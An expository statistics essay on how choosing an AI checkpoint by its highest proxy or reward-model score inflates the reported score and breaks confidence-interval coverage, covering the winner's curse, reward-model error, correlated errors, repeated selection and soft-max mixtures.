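# Confidence intervals for an AI checkpoint chosen by its proxy score, and what soft-max selection can repair

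## The selection procedure and the quantities an interval might cover

While training a language model, a developer saves its parameters from time to time, and each saved version is a checkpoint. Other training recipes, data mixtures and random seeds produce more candidates. In checkpoint selection, the developer keeps one candidate and discards the rest. Each candidate is a policy, which is a rule, usually partly random, that maps a prompt to a response. The developer wants the policy whose responses experts rate highest, but having experts rate every candidate on every prompt costs too much, so the developer uses a cheaper proxy score instead.

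The true label (some papers call it the oracle label) is the outcome the developer cares about, such as an expert's rating, and it is expensive to collect. A proxy score is a cheaper substitute. It usually comes from a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Developers typically train the reward model on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. A proxy score can also come from an AI judge, a general-purpose language model that the developer instructs to grade responses. In argmax selection, the developer averages each checkpoint's proxy scores over a set of prompts, keeps the checkpoint with the highest average, and reports that average, often with a confidence interval around it.

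### Developers who select by a proxy score

In *What should post-training optimize?*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) followed this procedure while comparing fine-tuning methods for language models. They scored every checkpoint with a reward model on 128 fixed validation prompts, kept the one with the highest average, and reported results on separate held-out prompts. *PragReST* (2026), a method for teaching models to understand implied meaning, takes its selection score from the same AI judge that supplied the training reward, using questions outside the training data. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) scored candidates on the same 100 documents by their win rate, averaged over two AI judges. For their one-billion-parameter models, they shortlisted seven of 31 runs.

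The practice is older than these examples. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, chose its final supervised model by reward-model score on a validation set. Validation loss was a poor guide because the models began to overfit on it after one pass through the data, yet further passes improved both the reward-model score and human ratings. Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) used reward only to shortlist four checkpoints with high reward on validation prompts. The researchers then chose among them by win rate and by reading the outputs.

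Validation sets stay small because every score requires the candidate to generate a full response and a grader to assess it. In *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, Chen and Li (2026) write that selection typically relies on a single pass over a finite set of items. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the choice as a decision under finite information.

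### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

Suppose a developer has K = 20 checkpoints and scores each of them on n = 500 prompts, drawn at random from the prompt distribution, the whole population of prompts the model will meet in use. Proxy scores lie between 0 and 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest that scores in this range can have. The average over 500 prompts then differs from the average over the whole prompt distribution by a typical amount, the standard error:

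standard error = 0.5 / √500 ≈ 0.022

The ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, here about 0.044, on either side of the observed average. Halving its width requires four times as many prompts.

Coverage is the share of hypothetical repetitions in which an interval contains its target, where the developer starts again each time with 500 new prompts. A 95% interval should contain its target in 95% of repetitions. The ordinary interval comes close to that when the developer names one checkpoint in advance and the target is that checkpoint's mean proxy score. After argmax selection, neither condition holds, because the winner may be a different checkpoint in each repetition and the developer wants to know about true labels. Coverage therefore has no definite value until the developer specifies the target.

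### Three checkpoints and their targets

A smaller example with three checkpoints illustrates the quantities an interval might cover. Each checkpoint k has a true performance θ_k, which is the mean true label it would earn over the whole prompt distribution. It also has a mean proxy score m_k over the same distribution, which the developer could learn exactly only with unlimited prompts. The number of prompts and the standard error are the same as in the running example.

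| Checkpoint | Observed average (500 prompts) | Mean proxy score m | True performance θ | Approximate chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 35% |
| B | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 60% |
| C | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 5% |

The developer sees only the first column of numbers, keeps B and reports 0.64. The last column gives the share of repetitions in which each checkpoint would score highest if the scores had normal noise that was independent across checkpoints. Real checkpoints are less independent. Chen and Li point out that candidates from the same base model often succeed and fail on the same prompts, which changes each checkpoint's chance of scoring highest but not the definitions below.

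*The true performance of the chosen checkpoint* is 0.58, the value of θ for B. It matters most for a release decision, because B is the model that would be released. It is statistically awkward because it depends on which checkpoint is chosen. In a repetition where A is chosen, the interval has to cover 0.62 instead.

*The true performance of the best checkpoint* is 0.62, which is the true performance of A, the checkpoint the developer has just discarded. This number is fixed across repetitions, and it is the highest true performance available among the candidates, whether or not the developer selects the checkpoint that has it.

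*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates these two targets for experiments in which a firm tests several treatments and deploys the winner. It defines the "selective" winner's curse as the reported score minus the true mean of the chosen option, and the "global" winner's curse as the reported score minus the true mean of the best option. The selective curse minus the global curse equals regret, the performance lost by deploying the wrong option. In the example, the selective curse is 0.06, the global curse is 0.02 and regret is 0.04. A developer who lowered the reported score from 0.64 to 0.62 would remove the global curse but still overstate B's true mean by 0.04. In the paper's simulations, too, corrections that did well on one target could do badly on the other.

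*The average performance of the procedure* weights each checkpoint's true performance by its chance of winning: 0.60 × 0.58 + 0.35 × 0.62 + 0.05 × 0.55, or about 0.593. No checkpoint performs at this level, because the figure describes the whole routine of drawing 500 prompts, taking the top scorer and deploying it. It suits a developer who runs the same routine for every release or wants to compare two such routines. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, define a target of this kind for automated prompt search. Their target is the performance on fresh data of the configuration the search returns, averaged over the search data and the search's own randomness, as distinct from the score of the configuration that happened to win. With a single candidate the distinction disappears, because the choice doesn't depend on the data.

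### Soft-max weights and the soft-max mixture

The remaining target comes from a gentler way of favouring high scores. Given observed averages s_1, …, s_K, the soft-max weight of checkpoint k is

w_k = exp(β × s_k) / [exp(β × s_1) + … + exp(β × s_K)]

The weights are positive and add up to one. The inverse temperature, β, sets how strongly they are concentrated on the checkpoint with the highest proxy score. At β = 0, every checkpoint has the same weight. At β = 20, the three checkpoints A, B and C have weights of 0.25, 0.55 and 0.20, and at β = 100, B has a weight of 0.98. As β goes to infinity, the top checkpoint's weight approaches one and the soft-max rule becomes the argmax.

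*The true performance of the soft-max mixture* is the average of the θ values, weighted by the soft-max weights. It is also the expected true performance of a single checkpoint picked at random with those weights as probabilities. At β = 20 it is about 0.584. At β = 0 it is 0.583, the plain average of the three θ values, and for very large β it approaches 0.58, the true performance of B.

Researchers use soft-max weights in two ways. Soft-max smoothing replaces the maximum of several means with their soft-max weighted average to estimate the maximum, and does not affect which checkpoint the developer deploys. In a soft-max draw, the developer chooses the checkpoint to deploy at random, using the weights as probabilities.

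*Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses smoothing in the context of medical and other treatments. Zhang and colleagues interpret the weights as probabilities, with each deployment using a single configuration drawn at random according to them.

"Temperature" has opposite meanings in this literature. In physics and most of machine learning, a high temperature flattens the weights. Zhang and colleagues follow that convention, with a temperature τ equal to 1/β. In *Inference on Optimal Dynamic Policies via Softmax Approximation*, Chen, Austern and Syrgkanis (2023) instead use "temperature" for the parameter that sharpens the weights, and they require it to grow fast enough with the amount of data. A "slowly growing temperature" in their sense is a slowly growing β, which moves the weights gradually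 towards the argmax as n increases.

The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores, because the weights depend on β multiplied by the differences between scores. Zhang and colleagues set τ = 1 in their main experiments, on accuracies between 0 and 1. With that setting, A, B and C would have weights of 0.330, 0.343 and 0.327, so a four-point lead barely changes the weights and the mixture is close to a plain average of the shortlist.

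Zhang and colleagues tested one method on mathematics questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with candidates from a random search. The method picks the top scorer on one half of the items, measures it on the other half, and averages over ten such splits. Its estimates were on average 2.25 percentage points above the soft-max reference. Because the measuring half plays no part in the choice, luck in the selection scores can hardly explain the excess. Most of the excess probably reflects a real difference between deploying the top scorer and deploying a near-average member of the shortlist. Zhang and colleagues caution that such differences combine estimation error with a change of reporting rule, and they separately compare each method with its own target.

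With all four targets in hand, the ordinary interval around the winner's score can be set against them. It runs from 0.596 to 0.684.

| Target | Value | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| True performance of the chosen checkpoint (B) | 0.580 | No |
| True performance of the best checkpoint (A) | 0.620 | Yes |
| Average performance of the procedure | 0.593 | No |
| True performance of the soft-max mixture, β = 20 | 0.584 | No |

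The interval contains only one of the targets, the performance of a checkpoint that the developer did not keep. Coverage is defined over many repetitions, so a single data set cannot establish it, but this example shows that the same interval can contain one target and miss another.

### Sampling luck and reward-model error

B's reported score exceeds its true performance by 0.06. If J stands for the chosen checkpoint, the excess splits exactly into two parts:

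reported score − θ_J = (reported score − m_J) + (m_J − θ_J)

The first bracket is sampling luck, which is B's average reward-model score on these 500 prompts minus its average over all prompts. Here it is 0.64 − 0.62 = 0.02. The second bracket is the reward-model error, which is B's average reward-model score over all prompts minus its average true label over all prompts. Here it is 0.62 − 0.58 = 0.04.

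Using more prompts reduces the effect of luck on the winning score. With 50,000 prompts instead of 500, the standard error falls to 0.0022, B wins almost every repetition, and its reported score settles near 0.62, with an interval of about 0.004 on each side. B's true performance is still 0.58, so the larger sample gives a much narrower interval whose center is too high by about nine times its half-width.

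Fresh prompts have the same limitation if the same reward model scores them. Chen and Li measure a winner's optimism as its score on the selection panel minus its score on an independent test panel. In their experiments each score records whether an answer is correct, so the proxy and the true label coincide and the difference reflects only luck. When the score comes from a reward model, the same subtraction cancels m_J and does not measure the reward model's error. The held-out prompts of Li and colleagues therefore keep lucky selection from inflating the reported reward, but they do not show how well that reward tracks human judgement.

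There is good evidence that reward-model error can be large. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared an AI judge's scores with oracle labels from a stronger model, on a benchmark of 4,961 prompts and five policies. Ordinary 95% intervals around the raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs. The policies were fixed in advance, so selection did not cause this failure. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes such errors to the limited range of a reward model's training data, which leads the model to give some kinds of response high scores that people would not endorse. It concludes that an unreliable reward model cannot select policies dependably. Argmax selection makes the problem worse because it favours checkpoints that the reward model overrates, as well as checkpoints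 whose scores were raised by a lucky draw of prompts.

Part of the error may be only a difference of scale. In *Rufus-Air*, an account of how a team at Amazon trained an open model, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a public reward model whose scores have no upper or lower limit. The preferred responses averaged 17.06 in one public data set and −4.23 in another, and the team warns against comparing such scores across data sets. Subtracting a true rating from such a score is meaningless until someone maps the reward onto the rating's scale. The running example assumes that the developer has already done this and that the remaining error is genuine disagreement between the reward model and the true labels.

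Soft-max weights do not remove this disagreement, because the developer computes them from the same proxy scores. The reward-model errors of A, B and C are −0.01, 0.04 and 0.03. Their weighted average at β = 20 is about 0.026, compared with 0.04 for B alone. Even equal weights would leave an average error of 0.02.

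## How picking the highest score biases the estimate and the interval

Suppose for now that each checkpoint's mean proxy score m equals its true performance θ, so that sampling luck is the only source of error. The checkpoint with the highest observed score will still tend to have a score above its true mean, which is called the winner's curse.

### Equally good checkpoints

In the running example, K = 20 checkpoints answer 500 prompts and each average has a standard error σ of about 0.022. Let all twenty have the same mean m, with sampling errors that are normal and independent across checkpoints. The observed average of checkpoint k is then

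s_k = m + σ × Z_k

where Z_k is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer reports the highest average, which is m + σ × max(Z_1, …, Z_K). Every checkpoint has mean m, so it makes no difference which one wins, and the average excess is

bias = σ × e_K

where e_K is the expected maximum of K independent standard normals. To calculate it, write Φ(z) for the chance that one standard normal falls below z. The chance that all K fall below z is Φ(z)^K, and the mean of that distribution is e_K.

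The same reasoning gives the coverage of the ordinary 95% interval, which extends 1.96σ on either side of the reported score. It contains m exactly when the largest of the Z's lies between −1.96 and 1.96. All K fall below 1.96 with probability 0.975^K, and all K fall below −1.96 with probability 0.025^K, so

coverage = 0.975^K − 0.025^K

The table applies both formulas to the running example, where a point is 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1.

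| Checkpoints K | Bias in standard errors | Bias in points | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 95% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 78% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.2 | 60% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.6 | 8% |

With 20 checkpoints, the bias of 4.2 points is almost as large as the interval's half-width of 4.4 points. With two checkpoints (K = 2), coverage is still exactly 95%, but nearly all the intervals that miss m lie wholly above it, whereas with one checkpoint only half do.

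Coverage does not depend on the number of prompts, n, because the bias and the width of the interval both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Four times as many prompts would halve both, so an interval around the top score among 20 equally good checkpoints covers the true value 60% of the time with either 500 or 50,000 prompts. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) describes how the bias builds up as data arrive, with the first quarter of the observations generating half of the total excess.

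K has to include every candidate that could have won, even if the developer never mentions the losers. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of the public ranking Chatbot Arena, found that one provider tested 27 private variants before releasing one. If 27 variants were equally good and had independent errors, the best score would exceed its true mean by about two standard errors on average.

Statisticians have described this problem in general terms. In *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) use the same model of independent normal scores and note that an interval falls short of its nominal coverage if it treats the winner as fixed in advance. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) develop corrected intervals, which a later section covers.

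### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an early general statement of this bias in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. It shows that the recommended option's true value is, on average, lower than its estimate, even if each estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler call the average shortfall "expected disappointment", and it equals σ × e_K when the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normal.

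The result does not need normal errors, independence or equally good options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let J be the checkpoint with the highest observed score and b the checkpoint with the highest real mean. Then

s_J − θ_J ≥ s_J − θ_b ≥ s_b − θ_b

The first inequality holds because no checkpoint has a higher real mean than b, and the second holds because no checkpoint has a higher observed score than J. The last expression averages zero, since b is the same checkpoint in every repetition and its score is unbiased. The other two expressions therefore average zero or more, so on average the reported score is at least as high as both the winner's real mean and the best available mean. These two expressions are the selective and global curses that Berman, Zhang and Zhao distinguish.

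The error is common in research on data-driven decisions. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 papers from *Management Science* that reported improvements from a learned policy. All but two used a predictive model to estimate what the policy would achieve, a method open to the winner's curse. Using separate data to choose and evaluate the policy did not remove the problem when the predictive model was biased. A reward model raises the same difficulty, as a later section explains.

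### A clear leader

The problem is worst when the checkpoints are equally good. If one is clearly better than the rest, it wins nearly every repetition, so luck has little influence on the choice and the ordinary interval works almost as well as if the developer had named that checkpoint in advance.

For two checkpoints there is an exact formula. Let Δ be the gap between their real means and d the standard deviation of the difference between their sampling errors. With independent errors, d = σ√2, or about 3.2 points in the running example. The average excess of the winner's score over its own real mean is

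bias = d × φ(Δ/d)

where φ is the standard normal density, the bell curve whose height is 0.40 at zero. Tied checkpoints have a bias of 1.3 points. A gap of one point barely changes it, to 1.2. It takes a gap of 6.3 points, or 2d, to bring the bias down to 0.2.

Smith and Winkler worked through a case with three options whose real values are −Δ, 0 and Δ. In their correction to the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007), the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard errors when the options are tied, 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard error apart, 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three. The chance of choosing the best option rises from 33% to 73%, 92% and 98% over the same separations. The original figure understated the disappointment because of a simulation error, giving 0.05 instead of 0.21 at two standard errors, so a leader needs a larger margin than that figure suggested.

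More rivals raise the margin further. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of methods for such problems, simulates 100 candidates, 99 with a mean of 0 and one with a mean of 0, 3.5 or 7 standard errors, and places an ordinary 90% interval around the winner. The coverage works out at about 0.6%, 77% and 90% respectively. It stays below 90% even when one candidate is really 3.5 standard errors ahead, because one of the 99 rivals often scores higher by luck.

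In the middle setting, the overall coverage also combines two very different cases. The true leader wins about 82% of repetitions, and in those the interval covers its mean about 94% of the time, above the nominal 90%. When another candidate wins, the interval almost never covers that candidate's mean. Perry and colleagues call coverage over all repetitions unconditional, and coverage among repetitions with a given selection conditional. A developer with only one data set cannot tell whether the winner is the true leader or a weaker candidate with a lucky score.

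The bias is also smaller on public benchmarks when one model clearly leads. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the winner's curse on 14 language-model benchmarks by resampling the tasks and ranking the models again. On the 114 telecom tasks in Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, the leader came first in 94% of resamples, and its score was an estimated 0.18 points too high. On the 50 airline tasks, where five of the seven models were too close to separate, the leader's score was an estimated 3.07 points too high.

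### Errors that all the checkpoints share

Independence is a poor description of checkpoints that answer the same prompts. An unusually easy set raises every score, and this shared luck cannot help one checkpoint to beat another. Suppose that each checkpoint's error is the sum of a part common to all of them and a part of its own, and that the common part accounts for a share r of the variance. The maximum then consists of the common part, which averages zero, plus the largest individual part:

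bias = σ × √(1 − r) × e_K

With r = 0.5, the bias for 20 equally good checkpoints falls from 4.2 points to 3.0, and the coverage of the ordinary interval rises from 60% to about 79%. If the checkpoints shared all their errors, r would be 1 and the bias would disappear. The formulas for independent errors therefore give an upper limit on the bias for equally good checkpoints with errors of this kind.

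Differences in quality and shared errors can enter one formula. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, assume that the candidates' real means are themselves spread around an average in a normal distribution. If u is the standard error of the individual part and v is the standard deviation of the real means, their result becomes

bias = u² / √(u² + v²) × e_K

When v = 0, the checkpoints are equally good and the bias is u × e_K, as before. A large v means the differences between scores mostly reflect real differences in quality. In the running example with r = 0.5, u is about 1.6 points. If the real means have the same spread, the bias falls again, from 3.0 points to 2.1.

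The reduction can be large in practice. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, and Xu and colleagues analysed a snapshot with 173 entries, two of which tied for first place at 79.2%. Their method identified a leading group of 13 entries that the tasks could not separate. Thirteen equally good entries with independent errors would have a winner's curse of about 3.0 points at that score, but Xu and colleagues estimated 0.9 points. In a simulation fitted to the same benchmark, where they knew every model's real mean, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. Both figures are well below 3.0, partly because all the models attempt the same tasks and partly because the 13 are unlikely to be exactly equal.

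An excess of 0.9 points is still large compared with the differences people care about on a leaderboard. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

Xu and colleagues also measured the winner's curse more directly. They ranked the models on a random half of each benchmark's tasks, scored the winner on the other half, and repeated this 200 times. On average across the 14 benchmarks, the winner scored 2.38 points lower on the half not used for ranking. The drop ranged from 0.14 points on a benchmark with 988 tasks to 7.83 on one with 50. The bias is smaller on the full benchmarks, since halving the number of tasks multiplies it by about √2, but a developer with a small validation set also faces a larger bias.

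*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, an August 2026 preprint, examines the correlation between candidates more closely. Its candidates are prompts for a fixed model, and a developer picks the one with the highest accuracy on a small development set. The study recorded which items each prompt answered correctly on three text-classification tasks with two small open models, then resampled these records with 1 to 100 candidates and 20 to 200 items. The bias grew with the number of candidates and shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of items. It reached 8.8 percentage points with 100 candidates and 100 items on Subj, which involves separating subjective from objective sentences.

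The preprint also estimates that pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent candidates. Prompts written by a language model overlapped the most. Each added at most a quarter as much diversity as a hand-written prompt or a paraphrase, and in some cases a tenth or less. A low effective count implies that correlation reduces the bias, although the preprint describes correlation as inflating it. The preprint's own comparison of corrections also suggests a reduction, because a correction that treated all the candidates as independent overshot so badly that the uncorrected score was better.

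An effective count of this kind should not go straight into the formula for e_K. On 100 right-or-wrong items the standard error is at most 5 points, so 3.5 independent candidates would give a bias of less than 5 points. The measured bias of 8.8 points would require about 16 independent candidates. The mismatch may arise because the preprint's corrections use an extreme-value bound, and such bounds are too high for small numbers of candidates. Hu and Tang note that the common approximation √(2 ln K) gives 1.67 for four candidates, while the true expected maximum is 1.03.

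### Choosing by the proxy and reporting true labels

The reward model may be wrong on average, contrary to the assumption so far. A careful developer might still choose the checkpoint by its proxy score, but then pay experts to rate its responses to the same 500 prompts and report the average rating with an ordinary interval. That average uses only true labels, so it doesn't include the reward model's error. It still includes some of the luck that helped the checkpoint win, because the prompts that happened to raise its proxy score probably raised its ratings too.

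Let ρ be the correlation between the two sampling errors of one checkpoint, in its average proxy score and in its average true label. Averaging over prompts leaves the correlation unchanged, so ρ is also the correlation between the proxy score and the true label from prompt to prompt. Write the error in the true label, in standard errors, as

W_k = ρ × Z_k + √(1 − ρ²) × V_k

Here Z_k is the error in the proxy score and V_k is a standard normal variable that is independent of all the proxy scores. The developer chooses by proxy score, so the choice carries no information about V_k, which averages zero for the winner just as it does for any other checkpoint. If the mean proxy scores are equal, the winner's Z averages e_K. The bias of the reported true label is therefore

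bias = ρ × σ_true × e_K

where σ_true is the standard error of the average true label. With ρ = 0.6 and the same standard error as before, the bias for 20 checkpoints is 0.6 × 4.2, or about 2.5 points. The ordinary 95% interval around the average rating covers the winner's true performance about 84% of the time, compared with 60% if the developer had chosen by the true labels themselves (ρ = 1).

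A good proxy makes this bias worse. When a reward model's scores follow expert ratings closely from prompt to prompt (a high ρ), a checkpoint whose score is high by chance tends to have ratings that are high by chance too. But a high ρ doesn't guarantee that the reward model ranks checkpoints correctly. Its scores could follow the ratings because both are higher on easy prompts, even if it consistently overrates one checkpoint's style.

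If the checkpoints share some of their errors, ρ and σ_true describe only the part of the errors specific to each checkpoint. A prompt that is easy for every checkpoint raises all their proxy scores and ratings without affecting which one is chosen.

Using fresh prompts for the expert labels sets ρ to zero, which removes this bias and makes the ordinary interval valid again for the chosen checkpoint. This adds little cost, because experts charge the same to rate 500 responses whether or not the prompts were used in the selection. The developer only has to generate new responses from that checkpoint.

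### Selection that repeats

Training usually involves choosing a checkpoint more than once. A developer may keep the best checkpoint so far and replace it whenever a later one scores higher on the same validation prompts. If these decisions do not affect which checkpoints are produced, the final winner is the same as from one argmax over all of them, and K is the total number tried. This reasoning does not apply when each new candidate is a modification of the current winner, because the candidates then depend on earlier decisions.

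Hu and Tang studied loops of this kind, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. In each round the model received its current instruction and some of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a selection set and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Most runs used the same selection set in every round. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 items held out from selection, to compare reported progress with real progress.

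They fixed the hypotheses of their main study in advance and ran it with small Qwen models on classification and grade-school mathematics, with eight runs for each of four combinations of model and task. When the selection set had 16 items, the score at the end of a run was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on the held-out items. With 256 items, the excess was only 1 to 5 points. Larger selection sets produced instructions with larger real gains on TREC, a question-classification task, but not on the mathematics problems.

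The curse recurs at each accepted change, though it is weaker after the first. In the first round with 16 items, the measured gains from accepted changes were too high by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 that the normal model predicted. For later changes that replaced an already selected instruction, the overstatement was 5.2 points. Hu and Tang suggest that it is smaller because a new candidate has to beat the current instruction's inflated score, so part of the candidate's own luck only offsets that inflation. The inflation still accumulates, and in the second half of the runs it averaged 13.6 points with 16 items. An inflated score can also keep an instruction in place when a better one comes along, but Hu and Tang could not establish how often the loops missed a real improvement this way.

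Requiring a positive result is a form of selection, even with a single candidate. Suppose a change lowers performance by one standard error. Its measured effect is unbiased over all repetitions, but the loop accepts the change only when the measurement is positive, and in those cases the measurement overstates the true effect by an average of 1.53 standard errors. This matters because most rewrites after the first round were harmful. Depending on the setting, only 4% to 39% improved on the instruction they were meant to replace.

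Established optimizers have the same problem. GEPA, a program that evolves prompts by reflecting on failures, picks its final prompt by validation score. Hu and Tang started it from a prompt it had already optimized and gave it 16 validation items. Its validation scores implied a gain of 25 points on both TREC and a set of banking queries, but held-out accuracy rose by 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on the banking queries. The validation scores overstated the gain because GEPA had used them to select the prompt. GEPA's developers report their own results on separate test sets.

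When Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 unused items, the bias in the reported gain disappeared and its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains, so a developer who wants to measure an improvement of a few points needs several hundred unused items.

### Whether the winner is really the best

A developer may care more about having chosen the best checkpoint than about knowing its exact score. Separate intervals around each score do not settle whether a checkpoint is the best, because that depends on how it compares with all the others. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, an ICML 2026 paper, resampled prompts in data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The top scorer was the model with the highest true mean in 0% to 58% of resamplings, depending on the benchmark.

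The paper contrasts these figures with the 95% that a reader might expect from a 95% interval. The comparison is a useful warning, but the two percentages refer to different events. An interval can cover the winner's real mean even when another model is better, and a low chance of picking the best model need not mean a large loss. In Smith and Winkler's example, when three options are spaced 0.4 standard errors apart, the best has only a 50% chance of being picked. The worst option is then 0.8 standard errors below the best, or 1.8 points in the running example.

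*The Leaderboard Lottery* proposes reporting a confidence set of plausible winners, using an existing method called multiple comparisons with the best. The method excludes a model only if another model's lead over it on the same prompts is too large to attribute to luck. The threshold for that lead allows for the number of comparisons, so that the set contains the truly best model in at least 95% of repetitions. In the paper's tests, the sets met this standard but were large, containing 8 to 35 models.

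The result on SWE-bench Verified is similar. In Xu and colleagues' resamples, the two tied leaders each came first about 30% of the time, and the next entry 26%. Their leading group of 13 does not have the same guarantee of containing the best model with a stated probability, because they built it to summarise how the ranking varies.

A developer with 20 checkpoints could use a confidence set to identify those that might still have the highest mean proxy score. Any of them would be a defensible choice on that criterion, and the developer could pick among them by cost or a further test. But the set gives no interval for the performance of the checkpoint the developer deploys.

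## Why standard large-sample theory fails when checkpoints are nearly tied

The usual justification for an interval of 1.96 standard errors is that, as the number of prompts grows, the error in an average score comes to follow a normal distribution centred on zero. This holds for a checkpoint that the developer names in advance, but for the highest of several averages it depends on how far apart the checkpoints' mean proxy scores are. Suppose again that mean proxy scores equal true performance, and let the target be the highest mean among the candidates, which is the true performance of the best checkpoint.

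### The delta method and the kink

Many reported quantities are functions of several averages, such as the ratio of two scores. The delta method is the standard way to obtain an interval for them. Close to the true means, a smooth function is almost linear, so its error is approximately a weighted sum of the errors in the averages:

f(s_1, s_2) − f(m_1, m_2) ≈ a_1 × (s_1 − m_1) + a_2 × (s_2 − m_2)

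The weights a_1 and a_2 are the slopes of f at the true means. A weighted sum of normal errors with mean zero is usually also normal with mean zero, which gives the ordinary interval.

The maximum of two means is differentiable wherever the means differ. If checkpoint 1 is ahead, a small change in its mean changes the maximum by the same amount, and a small change in the other mean has no effect, so the slopes are 1 and 0. They switch to 0 and 1 when checkpoint 2 is ahead. Where the means are equal, the function has a kink, and no single pair of slopes describes it. If sampling errors shift two tied averages by h_1 and h_2, the maximum shifts by max(h_1, h_2). Errors of +1 and −1 point raise it by one point, and so do errors of −1 and +1. A weighted sum of the errors would have opposite signs in the two cases or be zero in both.

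*Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (Fang and Santos, 2014) uses the maximum of two means as one of its main examples. Such functions have a well-defined rate of change in each direction, which is enough to derive the large-sample distribution of the estimate. That distribution is generally not normal at a kink, which for the maximum is where the two means are equal.

### Two checkpoints at different distances

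Suppose checkpoint 1 is at least as good as checkpoint 2, and their averages have the same standard error. Let Z_1 and Z_2 be the errors in these averages, measured in standard errors, and assume they are independent.

With a fixed gap, such as three points, checkpoint 1 clearly leads once there are enough prompts. The error in the highest average is then Z_1, and the ordinary interval is correct.

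At an exact tie, the error is max(Z_1, Z_2), no matter how many prompts the developer uses. It is positive in three out of four repetitions. Its mean is 0.56 standard errors, the bias given earlier for two equally good checkpoints. Berman and colleagues show that if the checkpoints have different standard errors σ_1 and σ_2, the mean is √((σ_1² + σ_2²) / (2π)).

Between these cases, let the gap be c standard errors. The error in the highest average is then

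max(Z_1, Z_2 − c)

The standard error is proportional to 1/√n, so holding c constant as n grows means letting the gap shrink like c/√n. This is a mathematical device, since real checkpoints do not move closer together when a developer adds prompts. It keeps the comparison equally difficult at every sample size, so the limit describes a gap about as large as the noise.

The table gives the average excess of the highest score, in standard errors. The last column gives the coverage of a 95% lower bound, which is the highest score minus 1.645 standard errors. A developer would use this bound to state that the best checkpoint is at least that good.

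| Gap c | Excess over the best mean | Excess over the winner's own mean | Coverage of the best mean by the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 90.3% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 94.6% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 95.0% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 95.0% |

A developer who knew c could correct for all this, but c cannot be estimated precisely from the data. The natural estimate is the observed lead divided by the standard error, and its standard deviation is √2 at any sample size. If checkpoint 1 leads by one standard error, a 95% interval for the true gap runs from −1.8 to 3.8 standard errors, which includes a modest deficit, a tie and a clear lead. Adding prompts narrows this interval in points but leaves its width in standard errors unchanged.

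### Pointwise and uniform validity

An interval is *pointwise valid* if its coverage approaches at least 95% for each fixed set of means as n grows. It is *uniformly valid* if the lowest coverage over all possible sets of means approaches at least 95%. Writing C_n(m) for the coverage with n prompts and means m:

pointwise: for every m, the limit of C_n(m) is at least 0.95

uniform: the limit of the lowest C_n(m) over all m is at least 0.95

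The difference matters more with 20 checkpoints. Suppose that one is ahead of 19 others, which are tied with each other, and that the errors are independent. The lower bound covers the best mean with probability 0.95 × Φ(1.645 + c)^19. In the running example, this gives:

| Gap | 500 prompts | 5,000 prompts | 50,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 point | 67% | 93% | 95% |
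| 0.1 points | 39% | 46% | 67% |
| 0 | 36% | 36% | 36% |

In every row with a positive gap, coverage eventually reaches 95%, so the bound would be pointwise valid if exact ties never occurred. But at any sample size, coverage falls almost to 36% if the gap is small enough, and the developer can't learn from a proof of pointwise validity which row and column apply. The bound covers the winner's own mean no more often than it covers the best mean, because the winner's mean is never above the best one.

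Kasy (2015), in *Uniformity and the delta method*, traces many such failures to the delta method and uses the absolute value as an example. The maximum of two numbers has the same kink, since it equals their average plus half their absolute difference. Kasy lets the true value be 1/n, which is never exactly zero. The delta method predicts that the estimated absolute value is too low half the time, but the actual probability goes to zero.

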